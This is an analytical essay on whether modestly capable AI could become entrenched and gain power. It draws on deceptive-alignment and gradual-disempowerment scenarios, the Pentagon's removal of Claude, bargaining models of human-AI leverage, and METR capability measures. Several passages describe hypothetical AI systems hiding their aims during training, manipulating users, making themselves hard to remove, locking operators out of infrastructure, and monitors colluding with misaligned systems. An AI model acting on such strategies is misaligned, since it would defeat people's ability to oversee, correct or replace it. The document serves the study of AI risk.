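Sotala's managers would come to depend on the adviser even if it had no aim of its own. In one of Ngo and colleagues' scenarios, a model develops a hidden long-term aim during training, before anyone starts using it. Its developers did not intend this aim, and the model understands that it is being trained. It behaves well because doing so makes people more likely to trust it and deploy copies of it, and makes training less likely to change its aim. Ngo and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*.

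The developers see a helpful model and release it widely. Copies work as personal assistants, and some manipulate their users' emotions or give them slanted information. People delegate more and more important decisions to them, until the assistants effectively control large companies or other influential organisations. People may also ask the assistants to design more advanced AI systems, which would give the assistants a way to pass on their aim.

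Ngo and colleagues contrast this with a scenario in which AI systems invent new weapons, gain access to factories that can make them and use them to attack or blackmail humanity. The assistants don't need to develop weapons or break into the organisations they end up controlling. But their deception has to last much longer and involve far more copies. If each of a million copies independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of visibly giving itself away, the probability that at least one does so within a year is about 63%. People might dismiss a single case as a malfunction but would be less likely to dismiss ten. Wide deployment makes an AI harder to remove, but it also gives people more opportunities to find a reason to remove it.

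Ngo and colleagues also assume that the assistants have artificial general intelligence, meaning they perform at or above human level on a wide range of mental tasks, such as running a company or developing scientific theories. Their sketch shows how people's trust could replace force, but it is weaker support for the claim that a much less capable AI could rely on trust in this way.

### A society that no longer needs people

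Kulveit and colleagues describe the most complete form of dependence, and their account is the hardest to reconcile with the low-threshold argument. People influence economies and states deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also because they are needed. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Businesses serve people largely because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work.

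If AI does that work, both kinds of influence weaken together. Workers who have been replaced have no labour to withdraw in a strike, and without wages they have less to spend. A government could tax AI companies and support everyone else, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Politicians might still hold office and pass laws while relying on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

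Gradual entrenchment doesn't need a single breakthrough to start it. But it does need AI that outcompetes people in almost every role, which could make its capability threshold higher than that of some sudden takeovers, such as Sotala's scenario in which an AI releases a plague.

People might also keep much of their bargaining power until late in the process. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first as AI takes over more tasks and collapse only later, before automation is complete. While wages are rising, people can still refuse to cooperate with an AI or do its work themselves, though they would lose something by doing so.

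The loss of human skills could start much earlier than the rest of the mechanism. Firms and students have less reason to invest in a skill if they expect AI to replace it, so a society can lose its human schedulers before AI schedules well. This would make AI harder to remove even if it had very little capability. AI also doesn't have to take over every job before switching it off becomes too disruptive. It might be enough for AI to run payments, electricity and food distribution, since a week without any of them would be a disaster.

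But a society that can't switch off an AI this week may still be able to replace it over five years if it has engineers, money and a government that wants to do it. Modest capability could therefore be enough to make an AI difficult, or even impractical, for one organisation to remove, and to let it steer as far as its overseers tolerate or fail to notice. It could even be enough to make AI in a few vital services too disruptive for a society to remove at short notice. The argument for a low threshold doesn't extend to an AI that keeps steering a society whose members know what it is doing and are working together to replace it.

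## Whether people do the integrating, and how hard it is to undo

The low-threshold argument assumes that people will make an AI hard to remove by building their work around it. People did a lot of this in 2025 and 2026. But in two well-documented cases, an organisation set out to remove a model that many of its users wanted to keep. One had nearly finished within seven months, and the other succeeded on its second attempt.

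### Trying a tool and depending on it

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. CTV News reports that OpenAI's models also reach more than two million businesses. These figures measure use rather than dependence. A weekly user could be someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every Sunday or an accountant who can no longer close her books without it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had over 900 million weekly users and over 50 million subscribers, so about one user in eighteen was paying. That share is only a rough clue to how many people depend on ChatGPT, since some may depend on the free version and many subscribers could cancel without much trouble.

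Official surveys have the same limitation. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 20% of EU firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. Among large firms, 55% did. But Eurostat counts a firm as a user if it has any one of several technologies, such as software that turns speech into text. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office counted 571 uses of AI at eleven federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or code, rose from 32 to 282. The agencies' lists include projects that nobody relies on yet.

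A more informative test would be what would happen if the AI stopped working for a week. Anthropic would probably struggle. According to Infobae's account of the company's October 2026 securities filing, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and engineers increasingly direct and review its work. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If they went back to their 2024 pace, they would produce about 98% less code, although that is a poor measure of useful work. In a September 2026 post, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. Few other organisations are likely to depend on AI this much, but Anthropic came to do so within months.

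The US armed forces have handed AI a lot of work but less formal authority. In CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, a source familiar with Claude's military uses says its main task was to sift intelligence reports faster than analysts could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, adds that during the war with Iran the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with a human in the loop while AI did work that used to take days. That is one target every 86 seconds. Even with many officers sharing the work, they could not keep up that pace without AI, and they have little time to question its output. Their position is much like that of Sotala's soldiers, who fire wherever the robot points.

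### Taking Claude out of the Pentagon

Claude entered the Pentagon's classified networks after Anthropic cleared the security reviews in late 2024. By early 2026 it was the only frontier model there. The Defense Department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label no American company had received before, and gave the armed forces and their contractors six months to stop using its products.

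Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) reports that the people who would have to do the work expected to need at least three months, and perhaps twelve or longer, to get a tool comparable to Claude onto the classified networks. Operators would have to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, work out again how to share data with intelligence agencies, and check that the new model behaved as they expected. The Pentagon was not sure how much it used Claude, and was reportedly asking its commands to find out.

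In March, Air Force Times (2026) carried similar warnings. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that sells security software to the government, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff had already gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel. Palantir had used Claude's coding tool to build parts of its Maven system, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild those parts. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) that it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the products used in operations in Iran.

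Some staff also delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to automate their work, according to Air Force Times. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the process in the hope that the government and Anthropic would settle. People defended Claude without needing any prompting from it, because they liked it and had spent months learning to use it.

The deadline slipped by only about a month, from 27 August to 2 September and then to 29 September, as the department issued new memos and restarted the countdown, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was less than a page long, until 21 May. Only the department's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative. The National Security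 Agency reportedly received a waiver, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the department also told officials to start with the systems where a fault would matter most, such as those for nuclear weapons and missile defence.

Contractors first had to find out whether they were using Claude, because software companies often build on one another's products and a firm might be using it without knowing. *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes contractors receiving several different demands in the same week. Some contractors only had to tick a box, while others had to audit themselves and their suppliers and could be prosecuted for a false answer. One form was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably have ticked either box. A government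 that needed to remove a misaligned model quickly might lose weeks finding out where the model was running.

By 10 September, six and a half months after Hegseth's announcement, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that Maven had moved months earlier and that its users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the change sound easy. But his claim that Maven had moved is specific, and people had expected Maven to be among the hardest systems to change.

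The courts could still have undone some of this work. In March a federal judge in California blocked one of the two legal designations behind the ban, but the other stayed in force. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Civilian agencies moved faster. The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026) reports that within days the Treasury, the State Department and the health department announced they were dropping Claude. A Treasury spokesman told FedScoop that about 100 engineers had used Anthropic's products for coding and had moved to alternatives easily. The State Department lost a little more, because it switched its internal chatbot to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model whose information ended in May 2024, according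 to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026).

The Pentagon case suggests that an organisation can remove an AI even after building work around it, and that the people who use an AI may overestimate how hard it would be to remove. The hospital board in the earlier example kept its scheduling agent because the head of surgery expected eighteen months of cancelled operations. If she was too pessimistic, as some of the Pentagon's contractors seem to have been, the board kept the agent for a bad reason. An AI can therefore become entrenched because people believe it would be hard to remove, even if they are wrong.

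This case may not generalise far, because Claude's integration into the Pentagon was fairly shallow. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, describes it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an agent acting by itself, with no connection to weapons. Even in September, one official told Vincent that the military's unclassified AI portal could not run agents or work inside an email inbox. An AI that ran payments or logistics by itself would be harder to remove.

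The other reason is that it took six and a half months, which is fast for a government changing suppliers but slow for one that has just discovered that its AI is working against it. The armed forces went on using Claude in a war after they officially labelled its maker a security risk. A misaligned model in the same position would have had months of notice and continued access to some of the systems it was about to lose.

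### Bringing back GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day, without warning. Many users protested, even though GPT-5 was generally more capable. Some had built their work around how GPT-4o behaved, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and the company soon did.

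OpenAI tried again six months later, announcing in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users by then, so this could still have been about 800,000 people. Some of them protested again, but OpenAI went ahead. Removing GPT-4o had become easier because most users had moved to newer models in the meantime, and OpenAI had made those models warmer and easier to customise.

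People had become attached to GPT-4o in a way that Treasury engineers apparently had not become attached to Claude. Training may have encouraged this. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter people excessively, and partly blamed its use of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Training a model on users' approval tends to produce one that people want to keep, even if the model isn't trying to stay in use. But users' attachment protected GPT-4o only while there were enough attached users to worry OpenAI. They could not stop the company from switching the model off, and most of them were not running anything that would break when it did.

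### When people lose the skill

The Pentagon's staff could go back to Excel because they still knew how to use it. An AI becomes harder to do without if people lose the skills it replaced. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this loss among doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Afterwards, the date of a patient's examination determined whether the doctor used the AI.

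The researchers compared the colonoscopies that doctors did *without* AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The six-percentage-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

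The study was observational, however, so something else may have changed along with the AI. The centres did 1,382 of these examinations in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, and tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Three months is also very little time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, though it may be enough to lose the habit of looking carefully.

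Suppose the AI did cause the whole decline. Before it arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found them in 25.3% with the AI and 22.4% without it, so a hospital manager would be right to conclude that switching it off would harm patients. Yet if the patients examined with the AI were similar to those seen before it arrived, it had made no one better off. Removing even a mediocre AI can do this kind of harm, which supports the claim that entrenchment needs little capability. Doctors could probably recover much of the skill with practice, but patients would be worse off until they did.

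### Switching models is cheaper than giving up AI

The Polish doctors may have come to depend on having *some* AI look at the screen with them, but the study gives no evidence that they needed one company's product. People can depend heavily on AI and still replace any given model, which is the main objection to step 3 as an account of how a particular misaligned AI could gain lasting power.

The difference is large in the hospital example, where the board would tolerate almost £200 million of waste before going back to human schedulers. Suppose a rival company offers an equally good agent that would cost £20 million to install. The board will then replace the old agent as soon as it expects to lose more than £20 million by keeping it. The old agent is as useful as before, but it has lost about nine-tenths of its room to steer, because its protection depends on the cost of the cheapest alternative.

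Recent experience suggests that this alternative is often easy. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to swap one model for another on a classified network. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin, the largest US defence contractor, expected minimal impact from the ban because it did not depend on any single vendor. Michael called the Pentagon's earlier reliance on one model a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute, because the leading company could change from month to month. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its unclassified portal on 31 August, alongside Google's Gemini.

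Changing what people have built around a model is harder. Pentagon developers stood to lose the agents they had made for searching large datasets, and Palantir had to rebuild parts of Maven. Kahn worries that people who have learned to catch Claude's mistakes will keep looking for those while its replacement makes different ones. Switching gets harder as people give a model more to do, but it could get easier if AI becomes good at rebuilding software for a new model. Anthropic says AI is already good at understanding old COBOL.

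Customers who can switch vendors don't always do so. In 2025, Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build on language models. Only 11% had changed vendors in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor. This shows that companies usually replace a model with a newer one from the same maker. The successor takes over the old model's work and often its access. The low switching rate doesn't show that customers were trapped, since satisfied customers also stay.

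### What could survive a switch

Replacing a model helps only if the new one doesn't have the same fault. Companies train their models on much of the same public text and with similar methods, so their models may share flaws. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, well above chance. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

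If every vendor's scheduling agent underestimated how long hip operations take, the hospitals would keep that problem however often they switched vendors. But a shared mistake is much weaker than a shared aim. Suppose each agent wants to stay in service and favours suppliers whose systems work only with its own. A rival that takes over will want to replace those ties with ties to itself, so the first agent loses its position even though its successor has the same kind of motive. An aim survives a change of vendor only if the new model wants the same outcome as the old one. This might happen if both agents wanted to hide their mistakes from auditors, since the second would have no reason to expose the first agent's mistakes.

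Inheritance is more plausible within one company. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write out sequences of numbers. They filtered the numbers to remove any reference to owls, then used them to train a second model that had started out identical to the first. After this training, the second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from about 12%. In other experiments, the researchers also passed on misaligned behaviour through data that looked harmless.

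The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so a model from another vendor probably wouldn't pick up its predecessor's aim this way. A new version from the same vendor might, if its developers built it from the same underlying model and trained it on the old version's output. Training a new underlying model from scratch would probably prevent this too. The experiments also involved simple traits that researchers had deliberately introduced, and they don't show that a model could choose to pass on a long-term plan.

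For the hospitals, an upgrade would be the cheapest change and the most likely to preserve a hidden aim. Moving to a rival's agent would cost the board £20 million and probably end the current agent's influence. The board would face the original choice, between losing £200 million and living with the problem, only if it found that every available agent had the same serious fault. By then the loss might be larger, because fewer people would remember how to draw up a rota.

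## What an entrenched AI could and could not control

Suppose every available scheduling agent has the same fault, and the hospital board gives up on replacing the one it has. That agent is now entrenched. It can send some orders to the suppliers it prefers, but it can't set the hospitals' budget, hire surgeons or change the law, and the board will still act if the agent wastes too much. People fear a takeover because of what an AI could do to them afterwards, and entrenchment doesn't obviously give an AI that kind of power.

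### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which powerful AI systems could disempower people.

- *Domination*: AI systems have illegitimate power over people, meaning that they can make people do things they otherwise wouldn't. A good basketball coach also has power over the players, but they consent to it and benefit from it, so the coach doesn't dominate them.
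- *Incapacitation*: people lose the ability to build good lives, for example by finding food and shelter, making friends and doing things that matter to them.
- *Disenfranchisement*: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

An AI can gain power without taking any from people, just as a researcher who cures cancer may grow rich while patients live longer. Bales points out that when people argue that AI systems with almost any goal will seek power, they mean this kind of power, the ability to get things done. To show that people would lose out, they need a further reason, such as that the AI might want people's labour, want to stop them from interfering, or take resources they need.

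The hospital agent has a little power over people, because it makes the hospitals pay more than they otherwise would, for its own purposes. Whether this is domination depends on the definition. One view that Bales discusses counts power over people as domination unless the powerful party uses it in order to benefit them, so the agent dominates the hospitals. Another view requires only that the people do benefit, so the shorter waiting lists might excuse the agent. Either way, the board can end the arrangement if it is willing to pay the removal cost.

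Incapacitation and disenfranchisement would take much more. Bales thinks they depend largely on whether AI systems have *broadly scoped* goals, which cover long periods and large scales. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, for ever, might have a use for control over civilisation, but one that only has to advise on a single share trade within the next minute does not. The hospital agent's aim of staying in service lasts for years but concerns only twenty hospitals. Many such agents might together take as much control from people as one system with broadly scoped goals would, but Bales leaves that possibility aside.

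Bales also argues that AI systems would have a reason to control people only within a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Systems below this zone are too weak to control people, while those above it don't need people's labour and are not threatened by their resistance, although they might still take resources that people need. Entrenchment probably extends this zone to less capable systems, since people hand over control that those systems could not have taken.

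Even within the zone, an AI might do better by trading with people than by forcing them. People who are attacked fight back, and they can use whatever AI systems they still control. Bales accepts that trade can give one side power over the other, as critics say of China's Belt and Road lending. But he thinks the case for disempowerment is most straightforward when force works better than trade, and an entrenched AI gets its position by being useful.

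He concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI, and that the arguments for expecting such AI are speculative. This limits the low-threshold argument, because a weak AI might become entrenched but would be less able to dominate people on a large scale or decide the future of civilisation.

### How much an AI has to leave for people

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models people and AI as two parties who bargain over a fixed stock of resources, and asks when people will stay at least as well off as they were before AI. The two can bargain without words, as long as each can affect what the other gets. In the simplest version of the model, the AI doesn't care about people, so the outcome depends on four things.

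- *Independence* is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human labour, institutions and infrastructure. It runs from 0, if the AI can produce nothing without people, to 1, if it doesn't need them.
- *The share people need* is the part of all resources that would make them as well off as before AI.
- *The upkeep share* is the part people must receive to keep their labour and institutions going. If they get less, the AI loses their help.
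- *The costs of conflict* are what each side would lose if they stopped cooperating.

Mohseni measures people's welfare as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of the resources and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1, so their welfare is 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, people need only a fifth of them to be as well off as before, because 5 × 0.2 is also 1.

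Suppose also that the upkeep share is no more than a fifth, and that the AI could make 100 units of whatever it wants if it had all the resources and people's help. If it leaves people a fifth of the resources, it makes 80 units. If it leaves them nothing, it loses their help, and its output is 100 units multiplied by its independence. It therefore prefers to leave people their fifth if its independence is below 0.8, and refuses if its independence is above 0.8. For example, it would make only 50 units alone at an independence of 0.5, but 90 at an independence of 0.9.

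Capability alone doesn't change this result. An AI ten times as capable would still compare 800 with 500 or 900 and make the same choices. The result depends on how much the AI still needs people, and becoming entrenched doesn't reduce that need. Even if the hospitals can't manage without their agent, it still depends on the people who generate its electricity and make its chips.

But even if a good deal for people exists, the AI may not offer it. As the AI's bargaining power approaches its maximum, people end up with no more than what they would have if cooperation broke down or what they get from the upkeep share, whichever is greater. Suppose a breakdown would leave people with half of the welfare they had before AI, and the upkeep share is a twentieth of all resources. The upkeep share would give them about 35% of their old welfare, so they get the 50% they would have after a breakdown.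 This can happen even if the AI depends on people completely.

Entrenchment, which Mohseni doesn't model, would affect how much people lose in a breakdown. With their old schedulers retired, the hospitals would be worse off after switching the agent off than before it arrived. Mohseni proves that the more people would lose in a breakdown, the 
smaller their share can become; it may also stay the same, but it can't rise. Entrenchment could therefore get an AI better terms without making it any more independent.

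Mohseni also solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. In 62.3% of them, some division of resources would have left both sides better off than without each other. If the AI did not care about people, the two sides reached such a division in only 36.8% of the combinations. The AI's bargaining power caused the difference. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. In another example, the AI's independence and bargaining power rise together, along with the harm a breakdown would do to people. People become worse off than before AI when its independence reaches about 0.34, although a good agreement remains possible until about 0.67.

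People's second source of leverage is the damage they could do to the AI. Suppose its independence is 0.9, but people could destroy 15 units of its output by cutting cables and raiding data centres. The AI would then have 75 units after a breakdown, so it prefers to leave people their fifth and keep the other 80. If it becomes ten times as capable and people can still destroy only 15 units, it would have 885 units after a breakdown but only 800 if it left people their fifth, so it refuses to share. The threat keeps working only if the damage people can do grows along with what the AI can produce.

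Once people have neither kind of leverage, they stay as well off as before only if the AI cares about them or can get what it wants without taking anything they have. Mohseni assumes that AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable, so the model can't show whether or when people would lose both kinds of leverage.

### An AI that others can replace

People gain little from being useful to an AI that can choose among them. Mohseni shows that if the AI can get the same help from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until the group that provides the help gets only what it would have in a breakdown. To have leverage, a group needs a *chokepoint*, meaning control of something the AI needs and can't get elsewhere.

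In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the computing supply. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it. At an independence of 0.5, everyone else already needs the AI to care about them a great deal to stay better off. This is because Mohseni assumes that they have less bargaining power and more to lose from a breakdown. With the small group's advantages, they would need no care from the AI at 0.5 either.

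Mohseni's result concerns only people's leverage over AI, but the same reasoning suggests that an AI with close substitutes has little leverage over people. If several agents could schedule the hospitals' operations equally well, none of them could demand much, however badly the hospitals needed scheduling. American farms once depended on horses and mules, but the animals did not control how the farms were run. Mohseni notes that most of these animals disappeared once tractors and motor vehicles could do their work.

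He does prove that if several AI systems want to work with people and people can choose only one, the systems will compete by offering people a larger share. This competition can't make an AI need people's help, however. In the earlier example, it could raise people's share to as much as half of all resources when the AI's independence is 0.5, but to no more than a tenth when it is 0.9.

The AI systems also have to be rivals. Mohseni points out that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, might bargain as a single party. The hospitals would then gain little from choosing among five agents built on the same model. An agent could also acquire a chokepoint of its own, such as the only complete record of what each supplier has promised to deliver. The board could guard against this by keeping a copy that a rival agent can read.

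### Entrenchment first, seizure later

An entrenched AI could become more dangerous if its position made it easier to seize power later. In the second scenario of *What failure looks like*, useful AI systems turn on people who have come to depend on them. Christiano expects this to happen during a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also describes a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. Their attempts to respond depend on the same automated systems.

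Christiano's *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* sets a similar story in a world that is hard to understand because so many AI systems operate in it. People now usually have to understand a job quite well before they can give it to an AI, but AI may take over the work of understanding it too. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a possible result in which AI runs so much of the economy that shutting it down would cause immediate collapse, and each country fears losing its markets to others if it slows down alone.

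In such a world, the agent that seized the electricity grid in the earlier example would have much less to do. Instead of breaking into ports and telephone exchanges, which copies of it would already run, it could lock the operators out with logins they had given it. It would also need fewer people to cooperate. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that automating key state functions could reduce the human support needed to seize power. A coup normally needs soldiers, clerks and engineers to go along with it, and any of them might refuse. If AI does their jobs, whoever controls the AI no longer has to persuade them. This would help a human plotter as much as a misaligned AI.

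Entrenchment would give an AI only some of what it would need to wipe out humanity. The Sociable reports that a study by the research organisation RAND identified four requirements: the aim of doing so, integration with key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection. People who install an AI throughout the economy provide the integration, and it has less need to persuade them because they have already let it in. But they don't give it the aim, and it still depends on them for maintenance. A RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that causing human extinction would be harder than many people think.

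People might eventually supply the maintenance workers too, by building robots. In one ending of AI 2027, a fictional account of the near future, the AI waits until there are enough robots before it kills everyone with a bioweapon. RAND warns in a paper on robotics that a software update might be enough to make millions of robots in ordinary use serve hostile AI. But robots that deliver parcels couldn't run a chip factory, so an AI that relied on them could still be far from self-sufficient.

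In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls the danger that integration creates a *global vulnerability condition*. In this condition, people keep their power only because AI systems choose not to seize it, because people succeed in restricting those systems, or both. He calls a vulnerability *local* if the AI could get away with something more limited, such as protecting its goals from retraining, without a serious risk that people lose control altogether.

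A single AI with a decisive strategic advantage is the extreme case, but a society could also be vulnerable to several AI systems that work together or rebel separately at about the same time. Suppose one AI runs payments, another runs the electricity grid and a third runs food distribution. None could take over alone, but people might not be able to cope if all three turned against them.

Carlsmith notes that such a scenario needs more explanation than a takeover by one AI, because every system involved has to be misaligned. If each of the three systems had an independent 20% chance of turning against people, the chance that all three would do so would be 0.8%. If they were copies of one model and always behaved alike, that chance would be 20%. Buying from several vendors therefore makes this kind of failure less likely, as long as their models don't share a dangerous aim.

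Other AI systems could also help by watching for trouble, but Carlsmith thinks this could create a new vulnerability, because the watchers might join in. One of Mohseni's results shows how this monitoring could fail. He assumes AI systems spread faster if they keep more resources, so a misaligned system has an advantage over one that leaves people a fifth of its resources. Suppose monitors catch 80% of misaligned systems and take half of what each one has. A misaligned system then expects to lose 40%, which is more than the fifth it keeps from people, so misaligned systems die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch a smaller share of misaligned systems as misalignment spreads. Once over half the population is misaligned, a misaligned system expects to lose less than a fifth, and misaligned systems take over the population.

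People might not know they were in this position. Stix and colleagues call loss of control *suspended* when disaster will come but hasn't yet, perhaps because an AI is still gathering resources or because safeguards are holding it back. People may be unable to tell whether this is happening, or why nothing has gone wrong so far. The danger may change each time they give the AI new permissions or a new job.

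This combined route could need less capability than a sudden takeover of a society that has not handed its work to AI. But it needs more than entrenchment alone, because the AI must be able to hide its aim while people can still remove it, then keep control once they know. Although the scenarios show how entrenchment could make a seizure of control easier, they don't show that an AI capable only of entrenchment could carry one out.

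### What entrenchment gives an AI by itself

If an entrenched AI never seizes power, it keeps operating until something better replaces it and has some influence over its own work. Neither is worth much to an AI with large ambitions. The extra time could be worth more, because people may come to depend on the AI further and it may receive new abilities that it could use later.

People can prevent some of this without removing the AI. In one version of Mohseni's model, they halt the move to more capable and independent AI, and keep the deal they already have, if they expect to get less from the next one. The hospital board could keep its scheduling agent but turn down an upgrade that would also manage the staff and run the maintenance robots. It wouldn't have to spend £200 million or cancel any operations. The expense and disruption of removing an AI therefore protect its current role, but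 don't oblige people to expand it.

Halting can leave both sides worse off, since the more capable AI might have produced enough to benefit everyone. In one of Mohseni's examples, where the AI doesn't care about people, people halt and both sides lose out in 65% of the possible futures he considers. The AI could avoid this by committing to fair terms in advance, but people would need a way to enforce those terms after it had become much stronger. Mohseni therefore recommends settling such terms while people can still halt, and tracking how much AI needs people as well as how capable it is. The hospital board may struggle to insist on fair terms if a competing hospital group accepts the upgrade and starts to attract the board's patients.

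## Which missing capabilities still bind

A hospital board can give its scheduling agent logins, money and authority, but an agent that tried to make itself irreplaceable would also need six abilities that the board can't grant. It would have to work reliably enough for people to stop doing the job themselves, keep the same aim through years of sessions and upgrades, and plan that far ahead. It would also have to know who could replace it, influence those people without their noticing, and coordinate with its copies in other hospitals. Most of the tests relevant to these abilities involve programming or research tasks that take hours or days, so there is far better evidence about reliability than about anything that takes years.

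### Reliability

People don't come to depend on an agent if they have to redo most of its work. The best-known measure of how much work AI can do correctly comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred such tasks, and fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can work alone, and agents usually finish several times faster than people.

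In January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, reached about twelve hours, according to Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do most of METR's tasks and few were long enough to challenge it. METR has since added much longer tasks and published new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

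These lengths are rough. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. If those times were all off by the typical difference between one professional and another, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3, so a twelve-hour horizon could really be about five hours or about twenty-eight. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28–47%.

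Agents do much worse at the work people give them than on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated that on METR's scale the best models as of 1 September could do 26.7-hour tasks with 80% success. The central estimate for real work at OpenAI was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gap shrank to a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google. Naam had to infer the benchmark figures from a different index, and he discusses the objection that some work tasks may be impossible. Neither problem seems likely to explain such a large gap by itself.

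OpenAI's own figures also vary widely by type of work. Its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running its models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

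Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results against its standards for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the best two models met 65% of those standards on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In a second round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

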